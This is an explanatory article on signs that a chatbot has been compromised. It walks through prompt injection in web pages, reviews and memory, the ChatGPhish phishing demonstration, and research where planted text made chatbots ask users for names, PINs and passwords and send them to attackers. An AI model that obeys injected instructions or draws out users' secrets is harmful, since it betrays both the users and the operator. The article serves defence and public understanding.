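# Signs that a chatbot has been compromised, and how to respond

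## What a compromised chatbot is and where an attacker gets in

A chatbot is compromised when someone has gained partial control of it without permission from either the person using it or the organisation that runs it. The attacker may control its answers, the actions it takes in other systems, its code, or the passwords and keys it holds. The operator is the organisation that deploys the chatbot and decides what it may read and do. The provider is the company that makes and serves the underlying language model. For the assistant on a shop's website, the operator is the shop and the provider is a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

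Consumer guidance usually presents the subject as a list of warning signs. Kaspersky's *What Is Prompt Injection and How Can AI Be Manipulated?*, a guide from the antivirus company, gives five red flags:

- The chatbot suggests doing something the user never asked about.
- Unfamiliar links or product recommendations start to appear.
- It asks for personal information that has nothing to do with the task.
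- Its tone shifts suddenly in the middle of a conversation.
- Its answers stop making sense or lose touch with the question.

The list is plausible, but it comes from a vendor that advertises its own security software on the same page. It cites no measurements, so readers can't tell how often any of the five signs accompanies a real attack or appears without one. Kaspersky acknowledges that odd behaviour may have another cause and that tampered answers often look normal. *Understanding prompt injections*, the comparable page from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, offers safety tips but no warning signs. To judge the signs, a user needs some idea of what happens between a question and its answer.

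### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a customer uses the chat window on a shop's website to ask whether she can still return boots she bought in August. The chat window is web code that runs in her browser and sends her question to a server. Small businesses often get this code from a third party. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins (ready-made add-ons for websites) found on more than 10,000 public sites. Seven of the plugins, built for the WordPress publishing system, send the question from the shop's own server to the provider. The other ten send it through the company that sells the plugin, so two organisations' software handles the question before it reaches the provider.

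A server then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives to write an answer. The context includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that the customer does not see. These might tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and apply the returns policy. The context also includes the conversation so far, which some part of the system has to store and resend with each new question. Eight of the 17 plugins leave that job to the customer's browser, and Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight checked whether anyone had altered the history on the way. A visitor could therefore insert fake messages and, in seven of the eight, pass them off as the operator's instructions. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed the flaw after the team reported it.

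To answer the question about the boots, the model also needs the shop's returns policy. A retrieval module searches a knowledge base of the shop's documents and web pages and copies the best-matching passages into the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some chatbots also have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from earlier sessions, such as the customer's shoe size. A session is one conversation and its accumulated text.

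The model can now write its answer or first call a tool, a function that the operator has made available. Here it would look up the order and find the date of purchase, and the result would join the context. A connector is a link that lets the chatbot read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a customer database, using credentials that the customer never sees. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, notes that many website chatbots look up orders, update profiles and email customers chat transcripts. Even the transcripts can do harm. The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire showed that a visitor could make some chatbots send phishing messages to other people from the company's own support address. His tests of customer-service chatbots earned him more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

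Last, the web code in the browser displays the answer and turns plain text into formatted paragraphs and clickable links.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

By the time the model starts to write, the system prompt, the customer's question, the returns policy and the order record have become one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole problem of prompt injection to this design, because the running model has no mechanism for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, so an instruction in a customer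 review influences the prediction just as one in the system prompt does.

Other technologies have fixed this weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Parameterised queries did something similar for databases by preventing the database engine from ever interpreting a visitor's input as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them separates commands from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can persuade to misuse its privileges, and he advises operators to limit the damage it could do instead of waiting for a cure.

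Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat. It is indirect when the text arrives in something the chatbot processes for someone else, such as a web page, a file, an email or a tool result. The victim of an indirect injection need not do anything unusual. The attack may work without any direct input from the user, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

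Providers try to restore the missing boundary through training. Each message in the context carries a role label, and the model learns to give system messages the most authority and retrieved text or tool results the least, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. This helps if the operator's software uses the labels correctly. Kaya and colleagues found seven plugins that inserted scraped website text under the system label, which gave any customer review on the page the same authority as the operator's instructions. In their experiments, injected text triggered unauthorised tasks, such as writing computer code, in 25–100% of cases when the plugin broke the role boundaries and in 0–25% when it kept them. A strictly worded system prompt blocked such tasks well but did much less to stop an attacker from influencing how the chatbot used its tools, which is the greater worry for a chatbot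 that handles orders and emails.

Correct labels may be a weak barrier too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to measure who the model took to be the source of a passage. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, when the labels marked it as the user's. An attacker can write in that style even though the provider controls the labels. Filters around the model reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers of checks and cut the share of successful attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, on models that providers have since replaced.

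### The places an attacker can control

Besides using injection, an attacker can change the operator's settings or steal a key, neither of which requires misleading the model. Where the attacker gets in largely determines how many people the attack reaches and how long it lasts.

| Place | What the attacker controls | Who it affects | How long control lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Text in the conversation, or in a page, file, email or tool result that the chatbot reads | Usually one user in one session | While the text stays in the context, normally until the session ends |
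| Stored memory | A false fact or instruction saved for later sessions | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Through every later session, until someone deletes the entry |
| Shared knowledge base | A document, review or scraped page that the retrieval module can find | Every user whose question retrieves it | Until the operator removes the text from both the source and the knowledge base |
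| System prompt or model | The operator's standing instructions, or the model and its settings | All users | Until the operator or provider restores a clean version |
| Surrounding web code | The chat window, the plugin or the code that displays answers | Everyone who loads altered code; one user where the flaw depends on a malicious chat or link | Until the party responsible for the code repairs it |
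| Credentials | Passwords, keys or access tokens that the chatbot or its connectors hold | One user for a personal connector; possibly all customers for the operator's own | Until the credential expires or its issuer revokes it |

How much harm a malicious sentence can do depends on where an attacker puts it. On a web page that one person asks a chatbot to summarise, it affects that person's session and comes back only if a chatbot reads the page again. In a shop's knowledge base, the same sentence can affect every customer who asks about the product. In a chatbot's memory, it can carry over into one user's later sessions, and some companies have already used this route to promote their own products.

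Exposure of the knowledge base is fairly common. Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot built on the most widely used plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customers' reviews or comments on product pages. The team asked each of those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 replied with details that could only have come from the reviews. The team planted nothing and found no attack, so 13% is an estimate of how many shops are exposed, not how many have been attacked. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers.

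Better training would not remove flaws in the web code around a model. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes one such flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts outside connections for people who handle sensitive data. Researchers at the security company Check Point got around the restrictions through the part of ChatGPT that previews web pages. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. An attacker who has stolen credentials, such as a valid access token, can use them from another computer without interacting with the chatbot.

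### Three things that resemble a compromised chatbot

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model break its provider's rules, for instance to produce forbidden content, in the user's own session. Kaspersky treats it as one form of prompt injection, while Kaya and colleagues separate the two by the parties involved. In their terms, a jailbreak sets a user against the provider, whereas an injection also involves the operator, whose application is subverted by an untrusted visitor or outside source. An ordinary customer needs to know who is steering the chatbot she is talking to. A screenshot of a shop's assistant swearing at someone who coaxed it to do so gives her no information about her own session. The distinction is less clear when the chatbot has tools. A visitor who misuses a transcript feature to send a phishing email is manipulating only his own session, but the email reaches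 a stranger.

A fake chatbot is one that a fraudster built or runs, perhaps on a copy of a bank's website. When it asks for card details, it is doing what its operator, the fraudster, wants. It can show the same signs as a compromised chatbot, but starting a new session doesn't help because the same fraudster still runs it. The web address is a better clue to a fake than anything in the conversation.

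A thief who steals a chatbot account can sign in as the user, and the chatbot will treat him as the owner. He may be able to read old conversations, change the memory and use any connectors the owner has set up. Attackers can also use a chatbot to get into other kinds of accounts. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) reports that in the first week of June 2026, attackers took over a number of high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Because the attackers were the ones talking to the assistant, the owners had no conversation in which a warning sign could appear.

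### How common injections are on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count so far of prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches, checked them by hand, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine.

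They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Only 285 hosts carried them. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The additional examples help describe what injections look like, but not how common they are, because the team had searched specifically for injections.

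One in 124,000 is a low rate, but it is a minimum, because the phrase list would miss disguised wording, most languages other than English, and text inside images. A site could also show an injection only to AI visitors and serve Common Crawl a clean page. The injections the team did find tend to persist. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection in that copy.

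In the Common Crawl sample, website owners had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own pages, and contributors such as the writers of job advertisements had placed another 17.6%. Comments and similar posts by users, the route that most threatens a shop's chatbot, made up 1.8%. Many owners wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their text, or to expose bots. The table lists the objectives the researchers assigned across the whole collection, with the effect a user could expect if an injection worked. One injection can have several objectives, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

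| Objective | Injections | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Random numbers, repeated words, nonsense |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | A refusal, or a notice about the use of the content |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | An out-of-place phrase in the answer |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | A sudden change of subject or style |
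| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Unearned praise, a recommendation, a link |
| Extracting data | 13 | The operator's hidden instructions in the answer, or nothing |

Of Kaspersky's red flags, answers that stop making sense get the most support from these counts. Unrequested recommendations and links get much less, since only about one injection in ten tried to promote a product, person or source. None of the objectives was to ask users for their personal details. That red flag may still be sound, but this survey provides no evidence for it. The few attempts to extract data deserve attention despite their small number, because Khodayari and colleagues found that they were aimed mainly at customer-support chatbots, which often have access to customer records and internal systems.

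A user who opens the web page to check will rarely find the cause, because about 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Most of these were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and others used tiny type or text that matched the background colour.

Few of these injections work. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, and checked all 5,200 results by hand. When the models received plain text, they followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs, or 8% for the smallest models. The overall rate fell to 1.1% when the page's markup was left in, but some of that drop occurred because long inputs often made the models fail altogether. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The plain-text result is probably the most relevant to shops, because Kaya and colleagues found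 that the plugins' scrapers mostly discard a page's structure and keep the visible text. However, summarising is a mild test, and the experiment did not measure whether an injection could make a chatbot misuse its tools.

Other evidence points to attacks that are crude but becoming more frequent. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an earlier version of its user page, reported that attackers had not yet adopted the technique to a significant degree. Google's own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to repel AI visitors, along with a few amateurish efforts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, and the rise may have started from a very small base. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection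 Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

Neither web survey covers private email, uploaded files or most social media. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two injections in court papers. Lawyers in Brazil put a command to the court's AI system in a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used white text in his filings to hide instructions for any AI reviewer to side with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and he lost his right to file electronically.

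## Sales links and product recommendations nobody asked for

An unrequested link is sometimes a sign of an attack, but it can also have an innocent explanation, such as advertising, which ChatGPT began to carry in February 2026. An outsider can get a link or a product into someone else's answer by planting text in a page the user asks the chatbot to summarise, in the chatbot's memory, or in the customer reviews that a shop's chatbot reads.

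### A web page that writes part of its own summary

In *ChatGPhish*, the security company Permiso describes a May 2026 demonstration by its researcher Andi Ahmeti, who used a web page to put a fake security notice into one of ChatGPT's answers. Ahmeti added a few lines to the README (the introductory page) of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In them, he instructed the model to follow every summary with an account notice, and he supplied the wording. He opened the page in Firefox, which has a menu command for sending a page to ChatGPT, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a notice of a new device on the user's account, with a link to a domain outside OpenAI's control.

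The notice appeared because of the injected instructions, but it looked convincing because of the way the chatgpt.com site displays answers. Models usually write in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. The site made links clickable and loaded images even when they came from the summarised page, and nothing in the reply marked them as outside material.

The attacker could also use images in two ways. The first was to replace the link with a QR code, which doesn't show its destination in readable form. On a computer, the browser shows where a link leads when the user hovers over it, and a password manager won't offer a saved password on the wrong domain. Scanning the code with a phone bypasses both safeguards. The second was to use an image as a tracker. Every time the browser displayed the answer, it fetched the image from the attacker's server, which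 recorded the user's internet address, browser type and the exact time, even if the user clicked nothing.

Permiso repeated the test on an ordinary web page about Kosovo, to check that the behaviour wasn't specific to GitHub, and saw it again. One result had no security notice, only a link under the heading "Additional Resources". That is harder to spot, because a summary of a web page might well suggest further reading, while a notice about the user's account would be out of place.

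All of this was a proof of concept on pages that Permiso had prepared. The company reports no victims and doesn't say how often the instructions failed, so its success rate can't be compared with the low one that Khodayari and colleagues measured. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* points out that Permiso had shown a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot in March 2026, using email summaries, so the weakness isn't limited to one product. For the person reading the answer, the chatbot is compromised for as long as the outsider's text stays in the session, because the outsider controls part of the answer. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself, which is true of OpenAI's servers and the user's account.

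Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the behaviour. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI's programme classed first as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), in a Russian security magazine, adds that Ahmeti asked how his finding differed from the earlier report and got no answer. The flaw was still open when Permiso published on 29 May. These accounts all date from around that time and mention no fix, so it is unclear whether the method still works.

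### A recommendation planted in memory

ChatGPhish depends on the user reading one answer and clicking. In February 2026 Microsoft described a slower method, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to a real assistant, such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, with a prewritten request in the web address. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens with the request already in the input box and, in the cases Microsoft describes, acts on it immediately. Along with a request for a summary of the article, the text contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the one to recommend first. If the assistant saves that instruction, it becomes part of the context in later sessions.

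The request reaches the model as the user's own message, so ranking retrieved text low in the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect against it. The instruction also looks ordinary, since people do ask assistants to remember their preferences.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, and food and recipes. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Every prompt contained wording meant to make the instruction persist, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Most told the chatbot to treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source on a subject such as cryptocurrency or a health topic. The most aggressive ones included entire passages of marketing copy, with a list of product features,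 for the chatbot to store.

Unrelated companies probably used such similar wording because they had the same tools. Microsoft traced the practice to CiteMET, a free package of ready-made code for these buttons, and to website plugins that do the same job. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Installing one gives a company some control over a stranger's chatbot without that person's permission, though the business owner may think of it as search-engine marketing.

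The study counted attempts and gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how many later recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. The study opens with an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking such a button. Microsoft also considers the technique already widespread, but 50 prompts are not enough to establish that without the total number of links examined. The count may also be too low, because it came from email and would miss buttons people click while browsing.

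A poisoned memory may produce a recommendation that looks like a normal answer. Someone who asks which invoicing software to use expects a product name, and the planted one fits the question. The click that planted it may have happened weeks earlier. Saved memories are listed in the assistant's settings, and an entry praising a company the user doesn't remember mentioning is good evidence of tampering. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain its recommendation and give references. The references are worth checking, but the explanation is less useful because the model writes it with the same planted entry in its context.

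A user can hover over the button before clicking to see the address. If the link opens an assistant and contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source", it carries instructions beyond a request for a summary. A company's security staff can search its logs for the same words.

### Customer reviews in a shop's chatbot

A shop's chatbot can pick up instructions that no customer has seen. Kaya and colleagues found shops whose chatbots read customer reviews, and they tested what a hostile review could do.

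Fifteen of the 17 plugins in the study can automatically collect text from the operator's website. In tests on prepared pages, all 15 collected visitors' comments along with the shop's own product descriptions. Many collect text again at intervals, so a new review can enter the knowledge base without anyone at the shop doing anything. At least one can copy the page a visitor is viewing into the chatbot's context.

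The researchers tested the attack on a chatbot they built on their own computers, not on a real shop's site. They gave it 35 product pages from Nalgene, a maker of reusable water bottles, and added a malicious comment about one product, with instructions to search the web for Hydro Flask, a competing brand. A simulated customer then asked an innocent question about the Nalgene bottle. The attack counted as a success only if the chatbot searched for Hydro Flask and included the resulting links in its answer.

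The team ran each set-up ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It varied how strictly the system prompt confined the chatbot to its job and how the plugin placed the scraped text in the context, because real plugins differ on this placement. The table gives average success rates for scraped text without tags around it.

| How the scraped text enters the context | Loose system prompt | Strict system prompt |
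|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 41% | 35% |
| As a separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 38% | 24% |
| As a message from the user | 31% | 38% |
| As an earlier message from the chatbot | 15% | 10% |
| As the result of a tool | 13% | 6% |

Labelling the review as a tool result, as model providers intend for outside text, gave the best protection. Even with a strict system prompt, 5–10% of attacks got through. Results also varied widely between models. When the plugin added the text to the end of the system prompt, some of the more capable models obeyed it in all ten runs, while several smaller ones never did. Kaya and colleagues think this is because the capable models are better at following additional instructions in a system prompt, including ones that shouldn't be there. Putting tags around the scraped text to mark it as data helped some models, OpenAI's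 more than the others.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The advantage of the tool label is more likely to persist, because it follows from how providers train their models. This attack also needs a chatbot that can search the web. In April 2025 the team found the search tool switched on in only 43 chatbots using the most popular plugin, which was then on about 7,600 sites. The plugin had introduced tools two months earlier, and the number of chatbots with search switched on has probably grown since. A comment that only makes the chatbot praise a rival would not need the search tool, but the researchers did not test such a comment.

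If such an attack worked on a real shop, the links could reappear for any customer who asked about the same bottle. The shop might have trouble finding the cause, because most of the plugins show operators the questions and answers but not the passages the chatbot retrieved. A mention of another brand doesn't prove an attack, because honest reviewers often compare products, and a chatbot that reads their reviews may repeat the comparison.

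Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds the review sections of a web page so a shop can leave them out of its chatbot's knowledge base. On ten shops' sites, it found the right sections with one false positive and cost about five cents a page. Rewriting the chatbot's tool-use instructions to include explicit rules against outside commands cut successful attacks by 40–75%. The team warned the makers of two popular plugins about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted when the study appeared.

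### Advertisements and app suggestions

A product shown beneath a ChatGPT answer may simply be an advertisement. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since been gradually extending them to "select regions", according to its page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The page has no fixed list of countries, but it refers to a separate list of places where businesses can currently buy ads, which changes as the test expands. The initial launch in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not include personalised ads.

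Ads may appear in ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans don't have them, and neither do accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18. Free users can also turn ads off by accepting lower usage limits. An ad normally appears below the response, in a single labelled unit. OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image and disappears when the image is finished. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update memory, have no ads. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics.

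OpenAI says that a separate system chooses the ads and that advertisers can't influence the model's answers. This is the company's own account, but users can check what they see against it. Under OpenAI's rules, a product recommendation inside the text of an answer is not one of its ads, even if it is labeled as one. Nor is anything that looks like an ad in a Plus or Pro account.

Some genuine ads will still look out of place. With personalisation on, the system can draw on past chats and memories, so an ad may relate to something the user discussed last week. It may also be in a different language from the conversation. By default, ChatGPT can't access the ads on the screen, so asking it about one won't help. The ad's menu has an option that explains why the ad appeared and another that shares it with the model.

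Before ChatGPT carried any ads, some users mistook its app suggestions for advertising. In early December 2025, several people, including paying subscribers, posted screenshots of ChatGPT suggesting that they connect the Peloton or Target app during conversations unrelated to fitness or shopping. OpenAI replied that nobody had paid for the suggestions, which came from its new system for using other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. It admitted that they fit the conversations poorly and turned them off while it worked on the problem. A user applying Kaspersky's list of red flags would have counted these suggestions as unfamiliar product recommendations and wrongly suspected that the chatbot was compromised.

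### Web addresses the model gets wrong

A chatbot can also send someone to the wrong website without any attacker or advertiser involved. When a language model has no search results, it predicts a web address as it does any other text, and the address may look right but be unregistered or belong to someone else.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, a company that sells protection against phishing, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. It phrased the questions as an ordinary customer might, for example after losing a bookmark. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The answers were worse for smaller banks and credit unions than for global brands, probably because the models were trained on less text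 about them.

Netcraft counted each domain once, however often it came up, so its figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. A correct address that appeared in twenty answers counted the same as a wrong one that appeared in a single answer. The share of users who would get a wrong address may therefore be a good deal lower. None of the domains in the breakdown was an active phishing site. The danger comes from the unregistered ones, because a criminal could register one and wait for visitors, as Netcraft's Robert Duncan explained in Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025).

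Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks ran a larger study, Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. They put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% of the addresses did not work, and security databases had already flagged 0.61% as malicious. These figures overstate how often an ordinary user would meet such addresses, because the researchers wrote their questions to provoke mistakes, often by asking for administrative or developer pages that might not exist. Half of the failures were wrong page names on real domains, where a user would see an error message rather than a fraudster's site.

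The security risk comes from domains nobody owns, because an attacker could register them, but the report is unclear about how many there are. It gives a total of about 250,000, while its breakdown includes only about 87,600 addresses on wholly invented domains.

Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered it on 31 March and put up a site to steal card details. In another case, a fake postal site offering a malicious Android app appeared 51 days after the model invented the domain. These cases show that models and criminals arrive at the same names. Unit 42 takes them as proof that criminals are exploiting the models' mistakes, but criminals can also think of plausible names for fake bank or postal sites on their own. One attacker had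 been using a name for eleven months before the researchers' system came up with it. The published cases include no victim who got the address from a chatbot.

Chatbots that search the web can recommend a harmful link without being compromised. When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google's free website service. The real site was further down. A fraudster had built the fake page, but Netcraft found no sign of hidden instructions, and Perplexity may simply have ranked a bad result too highly. A customer who entered a password on the page would still be giving it to a thief.

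### Telling the cases apart

No single feature separates an attack from an advertisement or a mistake, but each cause tends to leave a different combination.

| Cause | Position | Label | Relevance | Destination | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text in a summarised page | Inside the answer, often at the end | None, or a false heading | Often poor | Unfamiliar domain, or hidden in a QR code | Only if the chatbot reads the page again |
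| Poisoned memory | Inside the answer | None | Good | The promoted company's real site | In later sessions, for one user |
| Hostile review in a shop's knowledge base | Inside the answer | None | Moderate, such as a rival product | A site other than the shop's | For any customer who asks about that product |
| ChatGPT advertisement | Below the answer, or beside an image in progress | Yes | Usually good | The advertiser's site | Varies |
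| App suggestion | Separate from the answer's text | The app's name | Sometimes poor | A prompt to connect the app | Varies |
| Wrong web address | Where the user asked for an address | None | Good | A dead, unrelated or lookalike site | May change when the user asks again |

An ad's position is a more reliable sign that it is real than a "Sponsored" label. A real ChatGPT ad appears separately from the reply and has its own menu for hiding or reporting it. An attacker who can insert a security notice into a reply can just as easily insert the word "Sponsored", but the text, links and images that Permiso managed to inject all appeared inside the reply.

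Checking for relevance catches crude attacks but easily misses more sophisticated ones, such as a poisoned memory. It would have exposed Permiso's fake account notice, but it would also have raised a false alarm over the Peloton suggestion.

The destination matters most when a link leads to a login page, a payment or a download. The familiar name has to be the domain itself, not just part of the address. The false Wells Fargo page had the bank's name in its address, but the domain was Google's. Even a genuine domain can host something a stranger made. In October 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on a fake model called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT website. It sent users to a bogus security check that told them to run a Windows command that could install malware. The attackers hadn't hijacked a chatbot. They had made their own with a feature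 that lets anyone publish a customised one, so the address in the browser was OpenAI's. For a bank or an email account, a saved bookmark or the address printed on a card or statement is safer than any link in a chatbot's answer.

If a chatbot keeps recommending the same product, a poisoned memory may be the cause. ChatGPT users can check by asking the same question in a Temporary Chat, which doesn't use memories or show ads. If the product still comes up, the cause is probably something else, such as a web page the chatbot found or its training data. If it disappears, the saved memories are worth checking. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it helps to ask several times.

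## Requests for passwords, payment details and personal facts

A compromised chatbot can get information from a user by asking for it in the chat, without sending her to an attacker's page. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) showed that an injection could also extract fictional personal details from a chatbot's memory without asking the user. But the attacker needs her to supply anything the chatbot can't read, such as a password she has never typed into the chat or a code that has just arrived on her phone.

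People are also more likely to answer a chatbot than a stranger's email because they started the conversation themselves, usually on a site they trust, and expect to answer a few questions. A friendly manner makes them more willing to answer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, draws on earlier research to argue that simulated empathy creates a one-sided sense of closeness, which makes sharing feel less risky.

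Many people volunteer personal facts to chatbots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found locations in 12.9% of the conversation turns it studied and health information in 11.7%. Because such details often come up in ordinary conversations, a question about where someone lives is a much weaker warning sign than a request for a password.

### How the answer reaches an attacker

An attacker who uses an injection to ask for information needs four things to happen:

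1. The instruction enters the context, usually in a page, file, email or review. The attack fails if the chatbot never retrieves that text or a filter removes it.
2. The model follows the instruction and works a question into the conversation. It may refuse, ignore the instruction, or ask once and drop the subject.
3. The user answers truthfully. She may decline, give a vague answer or make something up.
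4. The answer travels back to the attacker. The model might put it in a web search, an email or the address of a link. The attack fails if the chatbot has no suitable tool, the application blocks outside connections, or the user doesn't click the link.

An attacker who has only planted text on a web page can't see the conversation, so even if the chatbot asks for a password and gets it, it may have no way to pass it on. The user can't rely on this, because she doesn't know whether the chatbot has tools that could send it. If the attacker has altered the chat page's code, that code can copy what she writes as she types, whatever the model does.

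### Demonstrations since 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, including parts the browser didn't display. The researchers hid instructions in a page telling the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't tell it how.

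In one session the researchers, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's job and plans for the day. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under a pen name or his real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community. The address ended with a personal access code, which was the user's name spelled roughly backwards.

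None of the early questions would look strange in a friendly conversation. If the user didn't give his name at first, the chatbot could ask again later, because an injected instruction stays in the context at every later step (*AgentSys*, 2026). In another test, Bing Chat offered a free Amazon gift card to a user who would "verify" an account. The researchers knew what the chatbot was trying to do, so their sessions don't measure how many unsuspecting people would have answered.

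Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025) later tested more sensitive requests in *VortexPIA*. They planted text in the outside data that six models received along with mathematics and cryptography problems. They had no access to the system prompt, which told the models not to ask for private information. In the most demanding version, the planted text was designed to make the models ask for 13 items, including the user's medical history, bank card PIN and email password. The two models tested on this version asked for 87.2% of the items on average.

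The study also reports an attack success rate of 90.9% for one model. Two language models, one of them the model being tested, graded each reply on how many questions it asked, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer. No people took part, so the figure doesn't measure how many users would have disclosed anything. Someone who wanted help with a maths problem might well become suspicious if the chatbot asked for her PIN.

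Some attempts failed before the model asked for data. Smaller models often refused, and one model sometimes solved a difficult problem but left out the request. Some reasoning models rejected the request in their written reasoning but still included a weaker version in the answer. Cui and colleagues didn't test how the information would get back to the attacker. They suggest that the provider might train a later model on the conversation, and the attacker could then extract the details from that model. This would be far less dependable than a link or an email, since the model would have to memorise the details first.

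*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version of the attack on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks with tools, read a planted instruction during one task and kept it in its conversation history, memory or saved procedures. During a later task, the instruction made the agent ask the user for missing details and use them for the attacker. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as sending the details to the attacker's address. This method and two others that didn't rely on asking each succeeded more than 50% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, the example the study highlights.

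The main tests used simulated tools, and another language model played the user and supplied the information. The results therefore show that current models can ask for data and misuse it, but not how often people would provide it. They also show that a chatbot may pick up the instruction to ask a strange question during an unrelated task, so the user may not find the cause in the conversation where the question appears.

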